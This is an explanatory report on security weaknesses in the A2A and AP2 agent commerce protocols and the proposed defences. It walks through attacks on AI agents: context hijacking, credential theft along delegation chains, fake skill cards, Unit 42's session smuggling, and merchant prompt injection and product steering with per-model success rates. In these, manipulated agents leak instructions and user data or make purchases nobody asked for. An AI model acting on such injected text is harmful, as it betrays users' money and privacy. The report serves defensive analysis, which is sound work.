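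Suppose a supplier's agent has spent weeks discussing prices with a hotel. A rival hotel, which has its own valid login, sends a message with the first hotel's context identifier and no task identifier. The server checks only that the identifiers are consistent. It opens a new task, and the model answers with the whole earlier conversation in its input. The rival can ask what price the first hotel agreed to. It can also plant a false statement, such as that the first hotel wants refunds paid into a different account, which the model will read when the first hotel next writes.

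The attacker has to know the context identifier. A long random one is hard to guess, but servers may accept identifiers that clients make up. Ghumare also advises developers to label their monitoring records with task and context identifiers, so someone with access to those records could find the context identifier there.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and refuse access to everyone else, unless the creator has agreed to share it. Servers already make this check for tasks, so the change should be easy. An operator can also adopt it without waiting for a new version of A2A.

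### Identity lost between agents

Each A2A connection has its own login, and the messages don't identify the user or the client. An agent therefore knows who called it but not who originally asked for the work. Lotfi and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this to steal a credential:

1. A user gives agent A a job, and A passes part of it to agent B, which the attacker controls.
2. B passes the work on to agent C. C needs access to an outside service, so it pauses the task and asks for a credential.
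3. The request goes back through B and A to the user, with no record of which agent made it.
4. The user sees a request that appears to come from A, obtains the credential and sends it.
5. B keeps a copy and uses it for other purposes.

The user can't follow the advice to send credentials straight to the requesting agent, because the protocol doesn't identify that agent. The service that issues the credential can't identify it either.

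Developers have run into the same gap when no attacker was involved. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents behind A2A. Eon found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. Its engineers would still choose A2A.

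Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, found that A2A also does not specify how much authority one agent may pass to another. They propose a rule that an agent can hand on only rights that it has itself. If R(A) is the set of A's rights and D(A, B) is the set it gives to B, then

D(A, B) ⊆ R(A)

If agents could not delegate more authority than they have, a buyer's agent that may spend £500 could not authorise a subcontractor to spend £5,000. Without such a rule, a prompt injection can spread. In Zheng and Zhang's models, when one program connected MCP and A2A, hidden instructions in an MCP tool's output led to delegation over A2A that exceeded the original authority.

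Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that travels with the work and names the originator and every agent along the way. A request for a credential would have to include this record. The credential should be a sender-constrained token that works only for its intended service, so B's copy would be useless. The user would still have to decide whether C, an agent they may never have heard of, should have access. Every agent in the chain also has to support the token, so a single operator can't close this gap alone.

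### Skills that nobody has checked

An agent's card lists its skills as names, descriptions and tags that its operator wrote. A fraudster can publish a correctly signed card for an agent that supposedly reconciles invoices. A client agent looking for that skill logs in and sends a firm's payment records. The fraudster's agent copies the records and returns an invented result, and nothing in the exchange breaks the protocol's rules.

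Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party sign a time-limited statement that an agent has a particular skill. Before a sensitive task, the client would check the signature with a key from its own list of trusted bodies, never with a key from an address on the agent's card.

The proposal depends on someone willing and able to test agents. It also needs an agreed meaning for each skill, which A2A does not provide. Ghumare notes that a model or the client's own rules must still match a task to an agent, so a certificate for "invoice reconciliation" might cover much less than the client assumes. The certificate also does not show how the agent will behave when the client uses it. For payments, a buyer is safer choosing agents from suppliers it already knows than searching cards for a skill.

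Lotfi and colleagues checked all three repairs with formal models. With A2A's existing protections, the software found an attack each time, and with the proposed repair it found none. They reported the ownerless contexts and the lost identities, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on the specification.

Another of the 11 weaknesses is that it is unclear which key to trust for a card's signature. Two others can only stall work. Agents that delegate to each other in a circle can wait forever, and a paused task has no time limit. The buyer's own software should therefore set a deadline.

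### A remote agent that asks too many questions

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent attacks the agent that delegated a task to it. The victim was a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the assistant passed the request to a research assistant that Unit 42 controlled.

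In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant answered them and gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra "processing" requirements, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. This demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from questions like those in the first.

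The user received the expected news summary both times. The extra exchanges appeared in a developer's view of the system but probably would not have appeared in an ordinary chat window.

A malicious agent can read each reply, change its approach and build up trust over several turns, whereas a document with a hidden instruction gets only one chance to mislead an agent. A2A's pauses for more input suit this kind of attack because legitimate counterparties can also have good reasons to ask questions.

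Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A, since any protocol that keeps a conversation's history would have the same problem. That is a fair point about the share purchase, because no message format can stop a model from following bad advice. The team had not seen the technique in real attacks, and the two demonstrations do not show how often it would succeed. Palo Alto Networks sells products that defend against such attacks.

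A signed card would only have identified the research assistant's publisher. Unit 42 recommends signed cards to protect against impostors but acknowledges that they don't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious.

### Confirming the action

Unit 42's main remedy is to have a person confirm any sensitive action through a channel that the model can't influence. When the model tries to buy shares, the surrounding software stops it and shows a fixed prompt in another part of the application, or sends a notification to the user's phone.

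This would very probably have stopped the purchase, as long as the software took the share name, quantity and price from the order itself. If the model writes the explanation, it can pass the attacker's story on to the user. The user also has to check every detail of the order, which was the weak point of the confirmation in *GreyZone*.

A confirmation prompt would not have protected the user's data, because the assistant leaked it through answers to ordinary questions, and no single answer looks like an action that needs approval. Keeping the data out of the conversation would be better. The financial assistant could give the job to a separate copy of itself that has only the request for news, without the portfolio or the purchasing tool. This follows David C's rule on a model's privileges.

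Fisher warns that an agent that constantly asks permission teaches its user to press "allow" without thinking. One solution Fisher mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees in advance to a set of actions. A firm could then keep individual prompts for rare events, such as a new payee or a purchase above a limit.

### Comparing the conversation with the task

Unit 42's other remedy is context grounding. At the start of a session, the client agent stores a summary of what the user asked for. It compares each message from the remote agent with this summary and ends the session if the subject has moved too far from it.

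One way to do this is to convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and measure how similar they are. If u stands for the user's request and m for the remote agent's message, the software could stop when

similarity(u, m) < t

where t is a threshold that the firm chooses. Another way is to ask a second language model whether the message fits the request. A second model would understand more, but the attacker's text would reach it too and might mislead it.

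An instruction to buy shares differs greatly from a request for news, so comparing the two might well catch it. The questions that extracted the user's data are harder to catch. To choose relevant news, a research assistant could plausibly ask which companies the user owns shares in, and then move gradually to other questions.

Payment fraud is the worst case for context grounding. In a conversation about an unpaid £48,000 invoice, a message with new bank details is on topic, so it would pass the check. A simple comparison with the account on file would stop it.

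False alarms also matter, because honest conversations often change direction. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the software catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of honest conversations. It would then interrupt about 111 honest conversations for every attack it caught. That might be acceptable if each interruption only causes a short delay, but not if the agent abandons the deal.

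Unit 42 describes context grounding but reports no test of it. A useful test would measure missed attacks and false alarms in long conversations, with attackers who know about the check and try to stay on topic. Until a firm has such results for its own agents, it should use context grounding to raise warnings, and rely on limited permissions and confirmation to protect its money.

### Other proposals for agent identity

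A2A leaves much of identification to other standards. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and distinguished four meanings of an agent's identity. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to a buyer.

| What has the identity | Typical evidence | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A hash of its trained weights | Which instructions and tools it has |
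| The configured agent | An Agent Card, or a hash of its instructions | Whether someone has steered it or stolen its credentials |
| The running program | A short-lived credential from a system such as SPIFFE | What the program will do next |
| The delegated right | An OAuth token | Who first granted the right, if several agents have passed it on |

Otsuka and colleagues judge SPIFFE, which issues credentials to running programs, ready for use, but A2A and OAuth only partly ready. OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of them. A2A's own contribution is to protect the integrity of cards.

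AGNTCY is one of several proposals that aim to fill these gaps. It combines an agent's identity with permissions for one specific task, so an agent hired to prepare a quote would not also be allowed to change an order. This limits the damage if someone steers the agent, although somebody still has to define the tasks narrowly.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would let an agent reveal only the parts of its card that a counterparty needs. The publisher signs a hash of each item, and the recipient checks the items it receives against those hashes. This would make it harder for an attacker to learn an agent's abilities in advance, which the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration required. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026 unless renewed.

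NIST has concentrated on agents inside organisations. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues listed the standards their project was considering, which included MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE but not A2A. In August, Fisher argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, instead of borrowing a user's password. Fisher also pointed to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the limits of an authorisation from one agent to the next. Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to adopt something similar.

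Agents that act for consumers are harder to identify, as Fisher acknowledges. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared their login with the agent, the shop may not be able to tell it is dealing with software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this is at an early stage.

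NIST plans to publish a practical guide with tested example systems. If the guide keeps to the February paper's scope, it will help a firm control the agent that pays its invoices but won't help it identify the supplier's agent that sends them.

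## Signed authorisations in the Agent Payments Protocol

An A2A login identifies the agent that places an order but gives the seller no evidence that a customer wanted the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides that evidence through mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2 extends A2A and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping and checkout. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, and work on the specification continues at the FIDO Alliance.

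### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **Shopping Agent** finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The **Merchant** sells the goods and signs the final checkout, which lists the items and the price.
- The **Credential Provider**, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase.
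- The **Merchant Payment Processor** handles the payment on the merchant's side.
- The **Trusted Surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

One company can play several roles. The Shopping Agent normally runs on a language model, but the Trusted Surface must not. The other three roles may use models to communicate, but they must run the checks the protocol assigns them in ordinary code, which persuasive messages cannot influence.

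The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method. It goes to the Credential Provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, none of which needs to know what is in the cart. A shared digest ties the two together:

d = H(merchant-signed checkout)

Both mandates contain d, a digest computed with the hash function H. If anyone changes an item or a price in the checkout, its digest changes and no longer matches the one in the mandates. The merchant's signature must also include some randomness. Otherwise a payment company could hash likely shopping carts until one matched d, and learn what the user had bought.

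UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so the signature on the mandate also covers it. After the purchase, the merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the corresponding mandate.

### With the user present or absent

When the user is present, they see the finished checkout on the Trusted Surface and approve closed mandates, meaning mandates for one specific purchase.

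When the user will be absent, they approve open mandates in advance. An open mandate contains the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum price, permitted payees, acceptable items or a date range. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its private key and presents them with the open ones. The open mandate therefore works much like a sender-constrained token. AP2 recommends an expiry time as short as the task allows.

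The recipient of the mandates checks that the closed ones satisfy every constraint in the open ones. A constraint the software doesn't recognise counts as a failure. A merchant that can't decide whether a purchase fits the user's wishes can return an error, which brings the user back to approve it in person.

AP2 offers two ways to sign on the user's behalf. The user can hold a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and payment companies trust, or the agent's developer can sign with its own key after the user approves. The developer's key is simpler to introduce, but everyone else must trust the developer to obtain real consent and keep the key out of the model's reach.

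### What the confirmation screen must show

The Trusted Surface is AP2's out-of-band check. The agent forms its request in a conversation that merchants and hidden text can influence, but the user answers outside that conversation. How well this works depends on the same conditions as a callback.

The screen has to be independent of the agent. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows this screen, the Trusted Surface, to be a separate wallet, a browser, a phone's operating system or a part of the shopping app that uses no model. The last option protects against a misled model but not against someone who has broken into the app and would control both the request and the screen, much as the Bybit attackers did.

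The user also has to be looking at the genuine screen. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user approves a decoy while a different mandate is signed underneath. It also describes prompts from an agent's tools that imitate AP2's request for consent. A user who always approves purchases in the same wallet app has a better chance of noticing an imitation.

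The hardest condition to meet is that the screen repeats the details of the transaction. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. According to the merchant's catalogue, the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without a payee. The agent turns this into an open mandate with a limit of $80 and no payee list. A second agent was supposed to catch such differences, but an earlier update had loosened its instructions.

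The Trusted Surface then describes the task as buying a camera expected to cost $50, and presents the higher limit and missing payee list as leeway for the checkout. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80. The screen shows all the terms, but with the merchant's excuse beside them.

An agent could also hide the real figures from the user. In one of the documentation's examples, the agent's request contains text for the confirmation screen ("USD 150.00", with a table of items) and, separately, the mandate contents to be signed. A Trusted Surface that displayed the text without comparing it with the mandate could show $150 and sign for $1,500. Aviv and colleagues therefore want the Trusted Surface to sign only what it has displayed, and to reject a maximum above the user's own limit.

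To do its job, the screen should show:

- the exact maximum price, and the total if the agent may buy more than once
- every permitted payee, or a plain warning that the agent may pay anyone
- the items, quantities and expiry time
- none of the merchant's explanations

The agent writes the mandate, so only the user can tell whether it matches what they asked for. Software can help by letting the user type the spending limit directly into the Trusted Surface. The software could then refuse any mandate above that limit, and the model could not reinterpret the figure.

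### One purchase with a price limit

The documentation follows the purchase of a pair of limited-edition trainers while the user is away:

1. The agent prepares two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate allows one pair of a particular model from one shop. The Payment Mandate allows up to $200 to the same shop, and refers to the Checkout Mandate by its digest. Both expire after an hour.
2. The user approves them on the Trusted Surface and leaves.
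3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the digest d of this checkout.
5. The Credential Provider checks the amount and payee against the open Payment Mandate, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the items against the open Checkout Mandate and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks the token, the Payment Mandate and the digest, and the receipts go out.

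The table shows what happens if something changes along the way.

| Alteration | Result | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The shop signs a checkout for $249 | Rejected, over the limit | Credential Provider |
| The payment names another shop | Rejected, not on the payee list | Credential Provider |
| Someone edits the amount after the agent has signed | Rejected, the signature fails | Credential Provider, processor |
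| A thief uses the Payment Mandate for another checkout | Rejected, the digest differs | Processor |
| Another program uses copied open mandates | Rejected, it lacks the agent's key | Credential Provider, shop |
| The checkout contains a different shoe at $199 | Rejected if the shop makes the check | Shop |
| The agent buys a second pair with the same open mandate | Rejected if a payment company keeps count | Optional |
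| The agent pays $199 for shoes that should cost $150 | Accepted | Nobody |

A different shoe from the one the buyer authorised gets through if the shop is dishonest, because the shop itself compares the items with the mandate and the payment companies see only the Payment Mandate. AP2 suggests that code on the buyer's side check the checkout before the agent signs anything with its key, which could catch the change.

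AP2 forbids the Shopping Agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, and relies on the agent's ordinary code to enforce this. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, the stronger duty ought to lie with the payment companies.

Some mandates allow repeat purchases on purpose. If a mandate permits n payments of at most M each, with a total budget of B, the agent can spend no more than

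min(n × M, B)

An agent allowed twelve monthly payments of up to $200 can spend at most $2,400, and a total budget of $1,000 lowers that limit to the budget. The budget limit holds only if someone adds up the earlier payments. Two Credential Providers that don't share records could each allow the full budget, unless the mandate also names a single payment method.

### Attacks through merchant text

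AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". AP2 instead relies on constraints to limit what a misled agent can do, so that the worst outcomes are "strictly bounded".

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what merchants can achieve with the text of a product listing. They ran the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2 on their own machines, with 51 fictional customers. They tested the sample agent for purchases made with the user present. This agent sets no constraints and uses Gemini Flash-Lite, Google's line of small, cheap models.

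| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card lookup | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods too | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Cart change | Tells the agent to alter the cart, for instance by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Product steering | Claims, for example, that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

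The researchers improved the wording of the card-lookup and cart-change attacks over three rounds, and the table shows results from the last round. The success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for card lookup, and from 14% to 34% to 56% for cart changes. These figures describe a merchant who keeps refining the attack against small models with no defence. No human subjects took part, so the tests don't show how many altered carts a shopper would have caught on the Trusted Surface. The card lookup exposed only a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which isn't enough to spend money but could make a later fraud more convincing.

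Product steering is the hardest to train away because the text contains no instruction. A model that has learned to ignore commands in a web page may still believe a statement about stock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials and acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

Larger models were not reliably safer. Steering worked in 23% to 73% of trials across 17 Google models, including 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a third product, or asked the merchant whether the cheaper one was in stock. Asking the merchant is another case of circular verification, since a merchant who had lied in the listing could lie again. The rates are also specific to model versions.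 Steering worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 23% of trials and on its successor in 73%.

Google's consumer assistant rejected a steering sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. Shopping agents normally receive merchant text by fetching web pages.

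### What the limits stopped

AP2's defence against these attacks depends on the constraints. Louck and colleagues took the successful manipulations from tests of 27 models and ran them through AP2's code for checking payee lists and price limits.

| Manipulation | Successful cases | Result with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | Payee list rejected all |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Price limit set at the requested price rejected all |
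| Extra item added without changing the total | 597 | Price limit accepted all |
| Dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight price limit rejected all, a generous one did not |

This is good evidence for AP2's approach where the constraints exist and are tight. But the agent's developer decides whether to set them, and an empty list of constraints passes every check. Of AP2's two sample agents, only the one for absent users sets them.

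A price limit also still allows overspending up to that limit. With the $50 camera and the $80 mandate, the merchant could take $30 more than the user meant to spend. If a user sets a generous limit to avoid interruptions, a merchant that steers the agent could take even more.

Constraints don't cover the card lookup because the agent asks for payment methods before any mandate exists. The simple remedy is for the Credential Provider to answer only requests about the logged-in customer. Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, goes further by never letting the agent name a customer and instead issuing a single-use token tied to the session, the cart and the merchant.

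To catch cart changes, A-VIP records each product and price as the merchant displayed it. It then rejects a cart with an item the agent never saw, a different price, a total that doesn't add up, or a payee other than the merchant that showed the product. In the tests, the token blocked the card lookups and these comparisons blocked the cart changes, and neither rejected a legitimate purchase. An additional filter that scans merchant text for suspicious wording did much worse. Attackers who could see its verdicts and rewrite their text got past it with 79% of cart-change instructions.

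None of these measures stopped product steering. A-VIP's comparisons accepted all 68 carts that resulted from successful steering, because each contained a real product at its advertised price. A-VIP's only response to steering is to ask the user to confirm when the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that didn't state a budget. It interrupted none of the eight that did.

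Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions and keeps the protection. This holds when the budget is close to the price of the product the user wants. A loose budget also authorises the more expensive product, so the merchant can steer the agent towards it without triggering the rule. A merchant who promotes an inferior product at the lowest price doesn't trigger the rule either.

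### Weaknesses around the mandates

Louck and colleagues studied what a merchant can write, while Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats from every party, including users, merchants, software operators and outsiders. Their catalogue has five families: manipulation of what the agent reads (10 threats), false authority (9), compromised software and sources of trust (13), failures to tie a mandate to the right transaction (9), and gaps in the evidence afterwards (7).

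They rated the severity of each threat with the formula

score = 0.97 × (V + A) / 2

V is a standard score for software vulnerabilities, and A measures how much an agent's autonomy adds to the danger. Attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has reported in use get a factor of 0.97. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for "high", in at least one type of system. For example, poisoning what the agent reads before it signs scores 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2. Replaying a mandate across several cooperating agents scores 6.7, but a firm shouldn't ignore it just because it falls slightly below the threshold.

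Eight independent experts applied the same method to a sample of threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity band. This shows that the method gives consistent results, but not how likely the attacks are, because Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system and had to demonstrate the eight threats on one they built themselves.

Several of the eight involve information sent alongside the mandates. A Payment Mandate can come with risk data, which helps payment companies decide whether to ask for extra proof such as a one-time code. In AP2's sample code, the Shopping Agent writes this data and nobody verifies it, so a fraudster with a stolen card can run their own agent and have it report a low risk and a completed code check. Aviv and colleagues propose accepting risk data only inside the signed mandate or in a signed statement from an authorised source such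 as the Trusted Surface. Another of the eight exploits the A2A messages beneath AP2. A lookalike address, with the digit "1" in place of the letter "l", moves the purchase to the older version of AP2 before there is a mandate to check.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 14 flaws in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2 that don't depend on misleading a model. Three occur only in the Python version, and the Go version handles them correctly. Eight occur in both versions or in code they share. The other three come from the specification, which doesn't ensure that a customer's email address belongs to the caller, that a one-time number is fresh, or that a mandate restricts the payee.

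Louck established most of these flaws by analysing the code. He also ran one live, and a merchant's checkout tools answered a program that had not logged in. Another flaw is a race in which two requests redeem the same payment token before either has marked it as used. When Louck measured this type of race, a single worker process never paid twice. Two processes did so in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the length of the gap between check and update, and in every trial when he synchronised them.

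These faults are in sample code, so a company that writes its own may avoid them, but many developers start from the samples. Even a valid mandate doesn't prevent a double payment if the software uses it twice. A firm that adopts AP2 should test how its version handles simultaneous requests and ask its payment provider to do the same.

### Sellers who cheat under their own name

Louck and colleagues assume in their steering tests that the protocol has authenticated each merchant correctly. A valid signature on the checkout proves that the merchant made the offer, but not that the merchant's claims about the product are true.

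The signed records could favour a dishonest seller. Suppose a shop falsely states that a $150 shoe is discontinued, and the agent buys a $199 one within the user's limit. The mandates and receipts prove that the user authorised up to $199 and that the shop delivered what it sold. The false statement was in the product description, which the signed checkout need not include. A buyer's agent should store the listing it relied on, with the time and address, in a log that the seller can't change.

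The records are more useful against a seller who delivers the wrong item or nothing, since the checkout shows what the seller promised. AP2 leaves others to handle such disputes. Aviv and colleagues point out that in a marketplace, the records may name only the marketplace, not the smaller seller who set the price and was supposed to ship the goods.

A payee list limits the agent to sellers the user has reason to trust. This reduces cheating by strangers, but it also removes much of a shopping agent's usefulness, which is finding sellers the user doesn't know. A reasonable compromise is a higher spending limit for listed sellers and either a low limit or in-person approval for everyone else.

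### Invoices paid by bank transfer

AP2 does little so far for the buyer who owes a supplier £48,000, because its first version was designed for payments that the seller collects, such as card payments. Real-time bank transfers are still on its roadmap, but the specification already describes how a merchant would confirm money sent to it and has a field for the payment service that starts a transfer.

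The larger gap is that a mandate identifies the payee by an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website, but not by an account number. This hardly matters for card payments, because the merchant's processor already has the merchant's bank details, but in a transfer the account number determines who gets paid. If a fraudster changes only the bank details on a supplier's invoice, the payment could still satisfy both the payee list and the price limit, because the name, website and amount are unchanged.

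AP2 allows new constraints, so a firm and its bank could define one that lists the accounts approved for paying each supplier. The bank, acting as Credential Provider, would check the account on every transfer against that list. Because unknown constraints count as failures, a bank that hadn't implemented the new one would have to refuse the payment. As with callbacks, the account details must come from the supplier record.

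The supplier could also sign its invoice as a checkout that includes the account number, using a key the two firms exchanged with their contract. That would stop a thief who had access only to the supplier's mailbox, but not one who had taken over its invoicing agent. The buyer therefore also needs the account constraint, so that even a correctly signed change of bank details stops the payment until someone has called the supplier.

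A firm can compare accounts in its own payment software without waiting for AP2. A mandate would add a signed limit that the bank has received and checked. The bank would then find it hard to argue that it had not been told what the agent was allowed to pay.
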